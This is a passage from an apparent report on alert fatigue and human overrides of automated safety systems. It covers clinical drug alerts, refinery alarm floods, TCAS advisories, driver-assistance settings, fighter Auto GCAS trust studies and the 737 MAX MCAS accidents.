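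Clinicians responded much more selectively to a rarer alert, which warned about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 of these alerts from 2020 to 2024. Clinicians accepted 40 percent of them when the patient had used such a painkiller before and about 96 percent when the patient had not. Overall acceptance stayed between 60 and 66 percent every year, so there was no sign of growing fatigue. The alerts concerned different drugs and patients from those in Alabama, so rarity may not be the only reason clinicians responded differently.

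Override rates also depend on how easily users can continue past an alert. At a hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 percent of problem prescriptions, warnings stopped 54.2 percent and reminders stopped 1 percent. The hospital reserved the stronger levels for more serious problems, so ease of continuing explains only part of the difference.

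### Fatigue as a decline over time

In a study of outpatient clinics by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 29 percent of duplicate-drug alerts but 85 percent of alerts suggesting a drug from the approved list. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, reinterpret this difference as a sign that clinicians were distinguishing between types of alert, because people who were just worn out by alerts would probably dismiss every type at a similar rate.

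Clinicians also overrode 60 percent of interaction alerts, and reviewers considered only 12 percent of those overrides appropriate. Ray and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have underestimated the interactions, or that the alerts were badly designed. If so, showing the severity more clearly would help more than reducing the number of alerts.

Researchers rarely make such distinctions. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a rule for deciding whether alert fatigue was present. That rule was based on the number of alerts clinicians received, not on how they responded. Ten of the 22 reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

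Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a busy season. The override rate is no substitute for this measure, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hospital's clinicians receive 1,000 alerts in a month, of which 100 are warranted.

| | First month | A year later |
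|---|---|---|
| Warranted alerts accepted, out of 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Needless alerts accepted, out of 900 | 20 | 50 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Appropriate responses | 96% | 90% |

The override rate stays the same while clinicians miss 30 more real dangers. The proposed measure falls by only six points, because most of the alerts are needless. A clinician who dismissed all 1,000 alerts would also score 90 percent. Hospitals that adopt the measure would therefore benefit from reporting the warranted alerts separately. They would also need someone to judge a sample of alerts regularly, which may explain why researchers so often settle for the override rate.

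Few long-term studies come close to this standard. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.6 million alerts to 112 clinicians in New York over three and a half years. They tested two explanations of alert fatigue: overload, in which people receive too much information to sort through, and desensitisation, in which they respond less and less to an alert as it becomes familiar.

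The results suggest that overload makes clinicians less likely to accept reminders. With each additional reminder per visit, such as one to give a vaccine, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given reminder. A clinician who accepts 20 percent of reminders at three per visit would accept about 10 percent at five. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. For six newly introduced reminders, acceptance did not decline over time.

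Ancker and colleagues did not check whether each alert was appropriate, so the additional reminders may have been less useful. Clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more of the other reminders, which conflicts with a simple account of overload.

Desensitisation can still occur with some alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent in 36 weeks. The nearly unavoidable block on two drugs in Philadelphia also became less effective over the months. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) found in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* that the override rate at two Boston hospitals rose to 89.7 percent over a decade. Without knowing how many of those alerts were warranted, we can't tell whether clinicians became less careful or the alerts became less relevant.

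### How many alarms a plant operator can handle

The best-known numerical targets for alarms in process plants come from EEMUA 191, a guide published by an association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm must indicate a problem that requires a timely response from the operator.

ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191 both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator as acceptable in normal running. ISA-18.2 sets the maximum manageable rate at about two every ten minutes, or 300 a day. EEMUA 191 rates an average of more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable.

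An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. Under ISA-18.2, a flood starts when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops to fewer than five in ten minutes. The standard recommends that floods take up less than 1 percent of the time. At ten alarms in ten minutes, the operator has one minute for each, whereas the operator in the earlier reactor example needed six minutes.

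### A twelve-hour flood at a refinery

On 20 September 2022, liquid naphtha, a flammable petroleum product, overfilled several vessels at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. Two employees released some of it to the ground, where it formed a vapour cloud that caught fire and killed them. The control room received 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board issues final report into fatal 2022 fire* (2024).

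The alarms averaged about one every 12 seconds, or 52 every ten minutes. Several operators shared them, but if there were five, each would still have received about ten every ten minutes for half a day. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the fire, concluded that the alarms overwhelmed and distracted the operators, who responded to critical ones late or incorrectly.

This is a different problem from the overrides in Alabama. During a flood of alarms, an operator may miss an important one because there isn't time to read it, even if the operator hasn't become used to alarms. The count can't show how much better the operators would have done with fewer alarms, because the disturbance that caused the alarms also made the plant harder to control.

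Averages can hide such a flood. Suppose a single operator receives 3,712 alarms on one day and 100 on each of the other 29 days of the month. The monthly average is 220 a day, which is below the 300 that ISA-18.2 lists as manageable. Twelve hours of flooding would exceed the 1 percent target when measured over the month (1.7 percent), but not over a year (0.14 percent).

The Board therefore asked the International Society of Automation to add targets for individual floods, according to its *Status Change Summary* on that recommendation. The targets would cover the number of floods and each flood's duration, alarm count and peak alarm rate. The Board reports that the refinery's new operator now tracks every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, and that staff review each case.

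### Pilots' responses to collision-avoidance instructions

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS gives the crew a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". On most aircraft the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre, so they can override the system by doing nothing.

Researchers at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, used a year of radar data to see how often pilots comply with collision-avoidance advisories (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*). The data covered more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe and included 1,256 first advisories. The researchers analysed the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds.

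In *What's going on up there?*, an article on the study, Drozdowski and Michalski report that eight seconds after the instruction, pilots had followed only 38 percent of the advisories correctly. In 58 percent, they had not followed the advisory or had flown the opposite way. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, gives the share of opposite manoeuvres as 34 percent.

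Even a pilot who matches the standard pilot model exactly is slightly too slow for the eight-second check. The model allows five seconds to react, followed by a gentle acceleration of 0.25 g. At that acceleration, going from level flight to a descent of 1,500 feet per minute takes another 3.1 seconds. The radar system also updates only every four seconds, so the timing is imprecise.

Michalski and Drozdowski therefore checked again after 12 and 16 seconds and added a second scoring method that allows for reaction time and acceleration. Compliance improved markedly at 12 seconds, but pilots still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly, so scoring explains only part of the problem. Results were worst for instructions to climb or descend. FlightGlobal reports that correct compliance with these never exceeded 30 percent, and that about half of the pilots did not reach the required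 vertical speed even with a generous margin.

The vertical distance between the two aircraft as they passed increased when pilots followed the advisory and shrank when they didn't. Airline pilots generally did better than cargo, military and business-jet pilots, while the type of aircraft made no significant difference.

The radar data can't show why pilots failed to comply. Some may have had good reasons. US crews, for example, may disregard an advisory when they can see the other aircraft and are sure of avoiding it. Fatigue from too many advisories seems unlikely, because the study found one for about every 7,200 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one roughly every ten years. Lack of practice is more plausible. In *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5 percent of pilots involved in an advisory that was not followed reported no TCAS training in the previous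 five years. Only about 30 percent of training covered the less common advisories that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude.

Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace and another that helps the crew follow them, using either the autopilot or guidance on the display. If the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, the pilot no longer has to react within five seconds to comply, but must still intervene if the advisory is wrong.

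Some crews also fly with TCAS set to give traffic warnings without instructions, or with the system out of service. Michalski and Drozdowski found relatively few such flights, but these aircraft lack the intended protection throughout the flight.

### Which safety systems drivers switch off

To measure how many drivers switch safety systems off, researchers at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) inspected cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service, so the results don't rely on what drivers say they do. *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports on 2,384 vehicles from six manufacturers in the Washington, DC, area.

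| System | Vehicles with it switched on |
|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 93% |
| Lane-departure warning or prevention | 87% |
| Visual speed warning | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | 14% |

The braking figure covers only the 293 vehicles for which the researchers recorded a setting, so about 20 drivers had left automatic braking off, too few to say much about their reasons. On most newer cars, drivers either can't switch it off or it turns back on at the next start.

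Annoyance is a leading reason for switching off warnings. Lane warnings sound far more often than collision warnings in normal driving, partly because many drivers change lanes without signalling, so the system correctly detects a lane departure that the driver intended. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* describes an earlier study of Hondas in which only a third of the cars had lane warnings on, while all but one had collision warnings on.

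Across several makes, lane systems were on in 51 percent of vehicles in 2016 and 87 percent in 2023. Newer systems more often steer the car back gently instead of only warning, and many vibrate the steering wheel instead of making a sound. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* concludes that carmakers have largely solved the problem of annoying alerts.

That may be too optimistic. Drivers were also more likely to leave the system on when they had to turn it off through a settings menu rather than with a button. Some of the increase could come from drivers who dislike the system but haven't found the setting. The two studies covered different manufacturers, and rates in the newer one ranged from 56 to 99 percent depending on the make. Even when the system is on, it may still fail to get the driver's attention.

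The speed warnings show that surveys can be a poor guide to behaviour. Over 60 percent of drivers in an earlier survey said they would be open to keeping an audible speed warning on, but the warning was on in only 14 percent of the vehicles that had one. The groups were different, and some owners may not have known the option existed. Still, people may approve of a warning in principle but not want to hear it every day.

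### How the settings differ

Low compliance has different causes depending on how often alerts occur, how much time people have and what it costs them to comply.

| Alert or intervention | How often it occurs | Time to respond | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug alert | About 1,000 a year for a typical clinician in Ancker's study | The order can usually wait | Changing the treatment, perhaps to a less suitable drug |
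| Plant alarm | One every ten minutes at the target rate, far more in a flood | Often minutes, but shared between alarms | Less time for other alarms |
| TCAS advisory | One per 7,200 flight hours | About five seconds | A short departure from the assigned altitude |
| Lane warning | Often, including during intended lane changes | Very little | Signalling or a small steering correction |
| Automatic braking | Rarely | Less than a second in the earlier example | Sudden braking |

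Clinicians have enough time to consider a drug alert because reviewing one takes little time. *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology* reported a median review time of seven seconds, although there were only 26 alerts. At that speed, reading all of the Alabama hospital's allergy alerts would take nearly 200 hours a year. The more serious obstacle is that so few alerts give clinicians new information. Dismissing them is therefore usually sensible but occasionally dangerous, as expected from the earlier alarm formula when dangers are rare.

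Pilots lose little by making a needless climb, so the burden of complying can't explain their poor results with TCAS. Reducing the number of advisories would probably help less than practice or an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre. Practice alone can't help a refinery operator who receives an alarm every 12 seconds.

These differences also limit where a decline from a baseline can reveal fatigue. A hospital can compare a clinician's responses in January with those in June because each month has enough alerts. An airline whose pilots each get one advisory in ten years has to combine the records of many pilots or test each one in a simulator, where pilots are more likely to expect the advisory.

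## What pilots say about automatic ground collision avoidance

Researchers have questioned fighter pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls a US fighter up when it is about to hit the ground. Fighter pilots often dive fast and fly low on purpose, so a system that takes control too soon could ruin an attack. In *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017) describe "fierce resistance" from pilots while the system was being developed, which took about 30 years.

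The Air Force wanted the system because pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. These crashes cause 26 percent of its aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. The pilot may be concentrating on a target or may have lost track of which way is up (spatial disorientation). A hard turn can also drain blood from the pilot's brain and cause a faint, which makes a warning useless until the pilot recovers. The pilot is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

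Ground warnings had disappointed the Air Force even when pilots were conscious. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) cites a Defense Department analysis from 2005–06, which found that the rate of ground collisions had not changed despite numerous warning systems. Some pilots had switched the warnings off because too many were unnecessary.

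### From prediction to hand-back

Auto GCAS uses the navigation system to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began immediately, and compares this path with the ground ahead. The comparison includes a buffer for errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction. The system does nothing as long as the predicted path clears the ground.

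When the path touches the ground profile, the autopilot takes over. It abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft clears the terrain, according to Edwards AFB, the California air base where test pilots flew the system. The autopilot then returns control to the pilot. As in the wall example, the system takes over only at the last moment.

The system starts a recovery without the pilot's consent, but the pilot can interrupt it with the paddle switch on the control stick or strengthen it by pulling harder. Lockheed Martin describes a student who did the latter after fainting during training and coming round during the recovery. Pilots can also switch the system off in advance, so the squadron in Edwards AFB's account has a checklist item to make sure it is on.

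Letting pilots override the system carries some risk when they are disoriented. An unconscious pilot cannot cancel a correct recovery, and a pilot who can see the ground clearly has little reason to, but one who feels level while diving upside down might mistake the recovery for a fault and cancel it. Disorientation is also the most common cause of the dives in the Air Force's record of saves.

### Why avoiding a collision ranks last

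The developers ranked three principles for Auto GCAS: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. Above all, the system must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft, and next, it must not interfere with the mission. Preventing a crash ranks third, even though it is the system's only purpose.

The ranking makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one version prevents 98 percent of crashes when it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they use it on only 60 percent of flights. If danger is equally common on all flights, it prevents about 59 percent of crashes overall. A more restrained version that prevents 90 percent and is always on does much better.

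*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the real system could have prevented up to 98 percent of past crashes of this kind. This figure is not a success rate measured in service.

### The nuisance budget

To avoid annoying pilots, engineers had to find out when an automatic recovery would feel too early. In flight tests that began in 1997 with Swedish help, pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up when they felt they had to. They then rated their anxiety at that moment. The ratings helped the researchers identify runs in which a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

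The nuisance budget is the time between when pilots felt they had to recover and the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. In an invented example, three pilots fly the same dive, and they must start to recover within 10 seconds to clear the ground. They pull up after 7.6, 8.1 and 8.5 seconds, leaving 2.4, 1.9 and 1.5 seconds to spare. A system that acted at 8 seconds would be too early for two of them. To avoid annoying any of the three, it has to wait until 8.5 seconds, so the budget is 1.5 seconds.

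The system's errors have to fit within this margin. If its estimate of the last moment can be wrong by 0.6 seconds in either direction, it must aim to act 0.6 seconds before the estimated last moment. In the worst case, it then acts 1.2 seconds before the true one, which still satisfies all three pilots. If the error can reach 1 second, the system may act 2 seconds early, and the engineers need a better map or better sensors.

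The budget from the real tests was also 1.5 seconds. Niedober and colleagues treat it as the total allowance for the system's errors, while Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, say the recovery begins at 1.5 seconds. In both accounts, the system should not act earlier than that.

Earlier projects had measured nuisance by height above the ground. A rough calculation shows why time works better. If an aircraft keeps a constant speed $v$ and pulls up with its wings level, the height it loses is

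$$\Delta h=\frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the dive angle below the horizontal, $n$ is the load in multiples of normal weight, and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². The table uses a speed of 250 m/s (900 km/h) and leaves out the time needed to roll upright.

| Dive angle | Strength of pull-up | Height lost in pull-up | Height lost in the 1.5 seconds before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 5 g | 24 m | 65 m |
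| 45° | 5 g | 450 m | 265 m |
| 45° | 2 g | 1,640 m | 265 m |

In the 45-degree dive, a 5 g recovery has to start at about 715 m to begin 1.5 seconds before the last moment. A system that always acted at this height would act about 16 seconds before the last moment in the 10-degree dive. Pilots would hardly tolerate such an early recovery on a low-level flight.

The last row shows why the recovery is so abrupt. A gentle 2 g pull-up would have to start almost seven seconds earlier than a 5 g one, long before most pilots would think it necessary. The test pilots accepted a recovery only if it was aggressive and timely. Volunteers in the racing simulator preferred smooth corrections to a last-moment switch, but they weren't trying to get as close to danger as they safely could.

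A real recovery gives a rough check on the formula. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, Auto GCAS took over an F-22 diving at 42 degrees and about 800 mph over the Pacific in March 2021. The aircraft lost about 850 m before it levelled out, compared with the 810 m the formula gives for a 5 g pull-up.

### Four reasons test pilots gave for trusting it

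Lyons et al. and Koltai et al. report on the same 15 test pilots, who had all flown with the system. The pilots were 28 to 65 years old and had worked with it for a median of 2.5 years. Each completed an online questionnaire and an interview of roughly 20 to 60 minutes. The researchers looked for common themes in the transcripts, and Koltai et al. also drew on observations of test flights, conferences and meals.

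Pilots trusted Auto GCAS mainly for its lack of false alarms. They said it did not act sooner than they would have themselves, which was the aim of the nuisance budget. They also trusted it because they had seen it work repeatedly in tests. Many had begun with what they called healthy scepticism, which test pilots learn in training.

The manoeuvre was another reason. Pilots learn to avoid hitting the ground by levelling the wings and pulling up hard, so the automatic recovery matched what they would expect a competent colleague to do. The last reason was a display that let them see a recovery coming.

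All the pilots flew a system with all four features, so the interviews can't show how much each feature contributed to their trust. If false alarms had been just as rare but the manoeuvre unfamiliar, the pilots might have trusted the system nearly as much, or far less.

About two-thirds of the pilots chose level 7 on the ten-level scale as the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with. At that level, the machine acts and then informs the person. Of 15 engineers from the programme, 80 percent chose the same level. Pilots may therefore object less to losing control for a few seconds than to losing it for no good reason.

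Several pilots said that Auto GCAS would help their colleagues but that they were good enough to do without it. Some decision makers took the harsher view that hitting the ground "weeds out the weak". Supporters therefore promoted the system as an improvement in combat as well as safety. Pilots told the researchers that they would trust a new system more readily if another pilot presented it, rather than a manager or an engineer.

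### Arrows that show how close the ground is

When the system detects a possible collision, two chevrons, or arrowheads, appear at the left and right of the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot. They point at each other, move together as the danger grows, and meet when the recovery begins.

Pilots can see from the chevrons, without reading anything, how soon the system will act. A pilot who is paying attention can recover before the system does, in a way that suits the mission better. A pilot who wrongly believes the aircraft is level may also notice the mistake when the chevrons start closing.

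But the same display shows how much further the pilot can dive before the system intervenes. Some test pilots worried that others would use it to fly closer to the ground. Pilots who test systems during development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test whether a system is ready for combat units typically wanted them on. Experiments on transparency have mostly tested whether a display helps people make decisions, not whether it leads them to take more risks.

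Koltai and colleagues fear that pilots who believe Auto GCAS will always save them could fly more aggressively and treat it as a combat tool. This worry has some support, since three of the 15 pilots said that having the system would change how they flew, and one said he had felt more comfortable flying lower with it.

Pilots would have to take risks far more often to cancel out the system's benefit. If it prevents 98 percent of crashes, they would have to get into dangerous dives 50 times as often before the number of crashes matched the number without it, or ten times as often if it prevents 90 percent. But the 98 percent figure may not hold for pilots who deliberately fly near the limit, because it comes from accidents in which nobody was relying on the system.

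### Pilots who fly with it in service

Test pilots help develop the systems they fly, so they may judge them more kindly than other pilots would, as Koltai and colleagues acknowledge. An online survey of 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots therefore covered a more relevant group. Their trust in the system was related to their own characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation.

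Only about 12 percent of the pilots, or roughly 17, reported having experienced an intervention. The rest had to judge Auto GCAS from training, its reputation and flights on which it did not intervene. This is hard to avoid with a system that acts only in emergencies, and it makes the stories pilots tell each other more important.

During the test-pilot study, the researchers heard gossip that Auto GCAS had failed on an aircraft that crashed, but the system had never been installed on that aircraft. They also met pilots who thought they had flown with Auto GCAS but had flown with a different system. A survey may therefore collect opinions about a different system unless it records which aircraft and software each pilot has flown.

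For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's early years in service. The pilots generally trusted the system, and trusted it more after hearing that it had saved lives. To the researchers' surprise, they said that an intervention did not damage a pilot's reputation. These pilots, too, thought the chevrons could change how people fly.

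### What pilots can and cannot report

Pilots are the best source on whether a recovery felt too early or what the chevrons meant to them. Aircraft data can show that a pilot cancelled a recovery, but the pilot has to explain whether the recovery was needless, frightening or unexpected. Interviews can also uncover problems that designers hadn't thought to measure, such as the false rumours.

Pilots are a weaker source on their own flying. A pilot may have started flying 30 m lower without noticing, or may not want to admit it, and a pilot who expects to take more risks may never do so. Three of the 15 test pilots answered yes. If they had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with anything from 4 to 48 percent of all pilots answering yes. They were not, so the uncertainty is even greater.

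Pilots may find it especially hard to predict how they would respond while disoriented. When they answer on the ground, they know that the automatic recovery would be correct, but if they were disoriented in the air, it would feel wrong. If they say they would leave the controls alone, that is therefore little evidence that they would.

The trust ratings have a similar weakness. Eleven test pilots marked on a graph how much they trusted the system and how capable they thought it was, both at first and at the time of the study. Their trust began below their rating of its capability and ended close to it. Koltai and colleagues interpret this as increasingly well-calibrated trust. But the pilots supplied both ratings, so the graph shows that their trust came to match their own opinion of the system, which could have been too high or too low. They also rated their initial trust from memory.

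Koltai and colleagues propose a simulator test of whether the chevrons change how low pilots fly. Only some pilots would have the display, and the test would compare how low each group flies with how low it flew on earlier flights. Flight data from squadrons with different default settings could answer the same question over a longer period, if the squadrons flew similar missions.

### Counting the aircraft saved

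Automatic ground collision avoidance has saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to the latest count, which the US Air Force gave in 2022 and The Aviationist repeated in November 2025. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots saved in the 12 F-16s. Each F-22 has one seat, so the total would be 15 aircraft and 16 pilots. An undated Air Force Research Laboratory page gives a total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

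The totals differ partly because counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. The clearest cases involve unconscious pilots. Popular Science reports that two F-16 pilots fainted over Nevada in 2020, and that Auto GCAS took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots would almost certainly have died without it.

An F-22 flight over the Gulf of Mexico in December 2016 is a much less clear save. The disoriented pilot was descending towards the water when an alert sounded at 1,540 feet, and recovered the aircraft without an automatic pull-up. The Air Force Safety Center counts this as a save because the pilot had not noticed the danger. Lockheed Martin counts only one of the three F-22 cases, a dive over Alaska in 2020. The F-22 version also acts at a minimum altitude that the pilot sets, so a crash can be less certain when it intervenes than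 when the F-16 version does.

The count of saves excludes needless recoveries and correct ones that pilots cancelled, so we cannot use it to estimate $q$, the chance that an intervention is right, or to judge how well pilots use the override.

Marine Corps aviators nevertheless pushed for a similar system on older F/A-18 Hornets after seeing Auto GCAS save F-16 pilots, according to NAVAIR (2025), the Navy's aviation command. The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the Navy will also begin installing Auto GCAS on its newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

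## Accident investigations of wrong interventions and wrong overrides

Accident investigators study wrong interventions and wrong overrides when the consequences are serious enough. They can often use flight recorders and plant logs to reconstruct to the second what a system sensed, what it did and how people responded.

### When automation surprises its operators

An automation surprise occurs when automation unexpectedly acts or fails to act. In 1997 Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings traced these surprises to the crew's earlier misunderstandings of what the automation is set to do, what it is doing or what it will do next. The crew may discover the misunderstanding only when the aircraft moves in a way it didn't expect.

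Researchers disagree about what causes automation surprise. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) tested two explanations in a survey of pilots. The first is that the pilot missed the problem by failing to monitor the automation properly. The second is that surprise is part of sensemaking, in which people act on a working understanding of the situation and revise it when something contradicts it. That understanding depends on colleagues, displays and procedures as well as on the pilot's own thinking. The survey data fitted the sensemaking explanation well, which suggests that telling pilots to pay attention will achieve less than giving them information that shows when their understanding is wrong.

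Stress makes it harder for pilots to revise their explanation of what is happening. *Dealing with unexpected events on the flight deck* argues that a startled pilot may stay with an explanation that no longer fits. It recommends practising varied and unpredictable situations, so that pilots have more explanations to draw on.

The table sorts the cases in this section by whether the automation was right and whether the operator prevailed.

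| | Operator prevailed | Automation prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| Automation wrong | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610, Ethiopian 302, Qantas 72 (briefly) |
| Automation right | Three Mile Island, Überlingen | F-16 pull-ups with an unconscious pilot |

The F-16 cases come from the Air Force's record of saves, because a correct intervention that works seldom leads to an accident investigation.

### Automatic trim on the 737 MAX

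The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and tend to push the nose up further when it is already high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' report on Lion Air 610, MCAS also kept the handling close enough to that of older 737s that pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator training.

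MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. It acted when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, exceeded a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts nose-down trim, but Boeing had designed this function not to work while MCAS was operating. To stop MCAS permanently, pilots had to move two cutout switches between the seats. These also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, so the crew then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

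Boeing originally limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests at low speed. Since the stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, two uncorrected activations could take it to the end of its travel.

### Three seconds to respond

In its safety analysis, Boeing relied on the pilots to contain a false activation of MCAS. Following guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, it assumed that they would respond correctly within three seconds and then trim away the extra force on the column. MCAS could move the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in three seconds and its full 2.5 degrees in ten.

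Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without a command from the pilots. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, notes that the tests did not include a faulty angle sensor, so the pilots did not face the false stall warning or the speed and altitude alerts that such a fault would also cause. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to correct each one fully.

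These assumptions affected the choice of hardware. Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, which may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours. The next category, "hazardous", allows only one in 10 million hours and would generally have required two sensors. KNKT estimated that sensors on the MAX failed about once in a million flight hours, but this rate is uncertain because it is based on so few events.

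Boeing relied heavily on pilots to keep control when the sensor failed. Failures that would destroy an aircraft must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By a rough calculation, if the sensor failed once in a million hours, pilots had to keep control in at least 999 of every 1,000 failures. To demonstrate this with 95 percent confidence, Boeing would have needed about 3,000 realistic simulator trials without a single loss of control.

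Pilots also did not know that MCAS existed. In 2016 Boeing proposed leaving it out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background and that pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving without a command. But a false MCAS activation looked different, because it came in bursts and stopped whenever the pilots used their trim switches.

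### The flight before the crash

On 28 October 2018, Lion Air engineers in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. That night the aircraft flew to Jakarta as Lion Air 043.

The captain's control column began to shake just after takeoff, a stall warning that continued for the whole flight of about 96 minutes. The captain gave control to the first officer, compared the instruments and concluded that those on the captain's side were wrong. After the crew retracted the flaps, the first officer found the column too heavy to hold back, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat pointed out that the aircraft was diving.

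The captain took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to notice that the stabiliser was moving without a command and use the cutout switches. MCAS activated 12 times in that period. When the captain switched the electric trim back on, the movement returned almost immediately. The captain then switched it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

This crew had some advantages. The captain knew that engineers had just replaced the sensor, could look around after handing over control, and had a third pilot watching. The brief return to electric trim also tested the diagnosis, although it exposed the aircraft to the fault again.

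The crew solved the problem in the air but did not fully report it to the people on the ground. In the maintenance log, the captain listed disagreements in speed and altitude and a warning light about control feel. He did not mention the stall warning, the moving stabiliser or the cutout switches, which someone had returned to normal after landing. The engineers in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft for flight.

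A missing alert contributed to this. The MAX was supposed to display a message when its two angle sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, the message appeared only on aircraft with an optional angle display, which Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT concluded that the captain would probably have reported the message, and that the resulting checks would have revealed the faulty sensor.

### Lion Air 610

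The next morning another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. The column shook again, and the speed and altitude alerts reappeared. MCAS activated when the crew retracted the flaps. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating, and then retracted them again.

According to KNKT's timeline, MCAS activated 21 times over about five minutes and trimmed the nose down for a total of 96 seconds. The captain kept control by trimming it back up, for about 120 seconds in all. Each correction worked but also reset MCAS, which then activated again.

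During these activations, the first officer was reading the unreliable airspeed checklist. The crew could not complete it because one step required stable flight. Meanwhile, the air traffic controller, unaware of the emergency, gave them eight heading changes. The stall warning may also have drowned out the turning trim wheel.

The captain then asked the first officer to take control, without mentioning the need for repeated trimming. Over the last minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for only about ten. The pull needed on the column grew to 103 pounds (47 kg), well above the 75 pounds that US rules allow for a short two-handed effort. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

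Boeing correctly expected pilots to react quickly. KNKT found that the captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated. But MCAS ran for ten seconds before the captain used the electric trim, and for eight seconds the next time. A test that timed only the first response would have missed this delay. The first officer's training records also described difficulties with handling aircraft, which may have contributed. Still, the design depended on every crew managing a fault that was harder to handle than the design analysis had suggested.

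### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered a change to the MAX's flight manual. The new text described the effects of a faulty angle sensor and told pilots to set the cutout switches to cutout and leave them there. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators in Ethiopia and elsewhere made airlines pass instructions to their pilots but did not require formal training.

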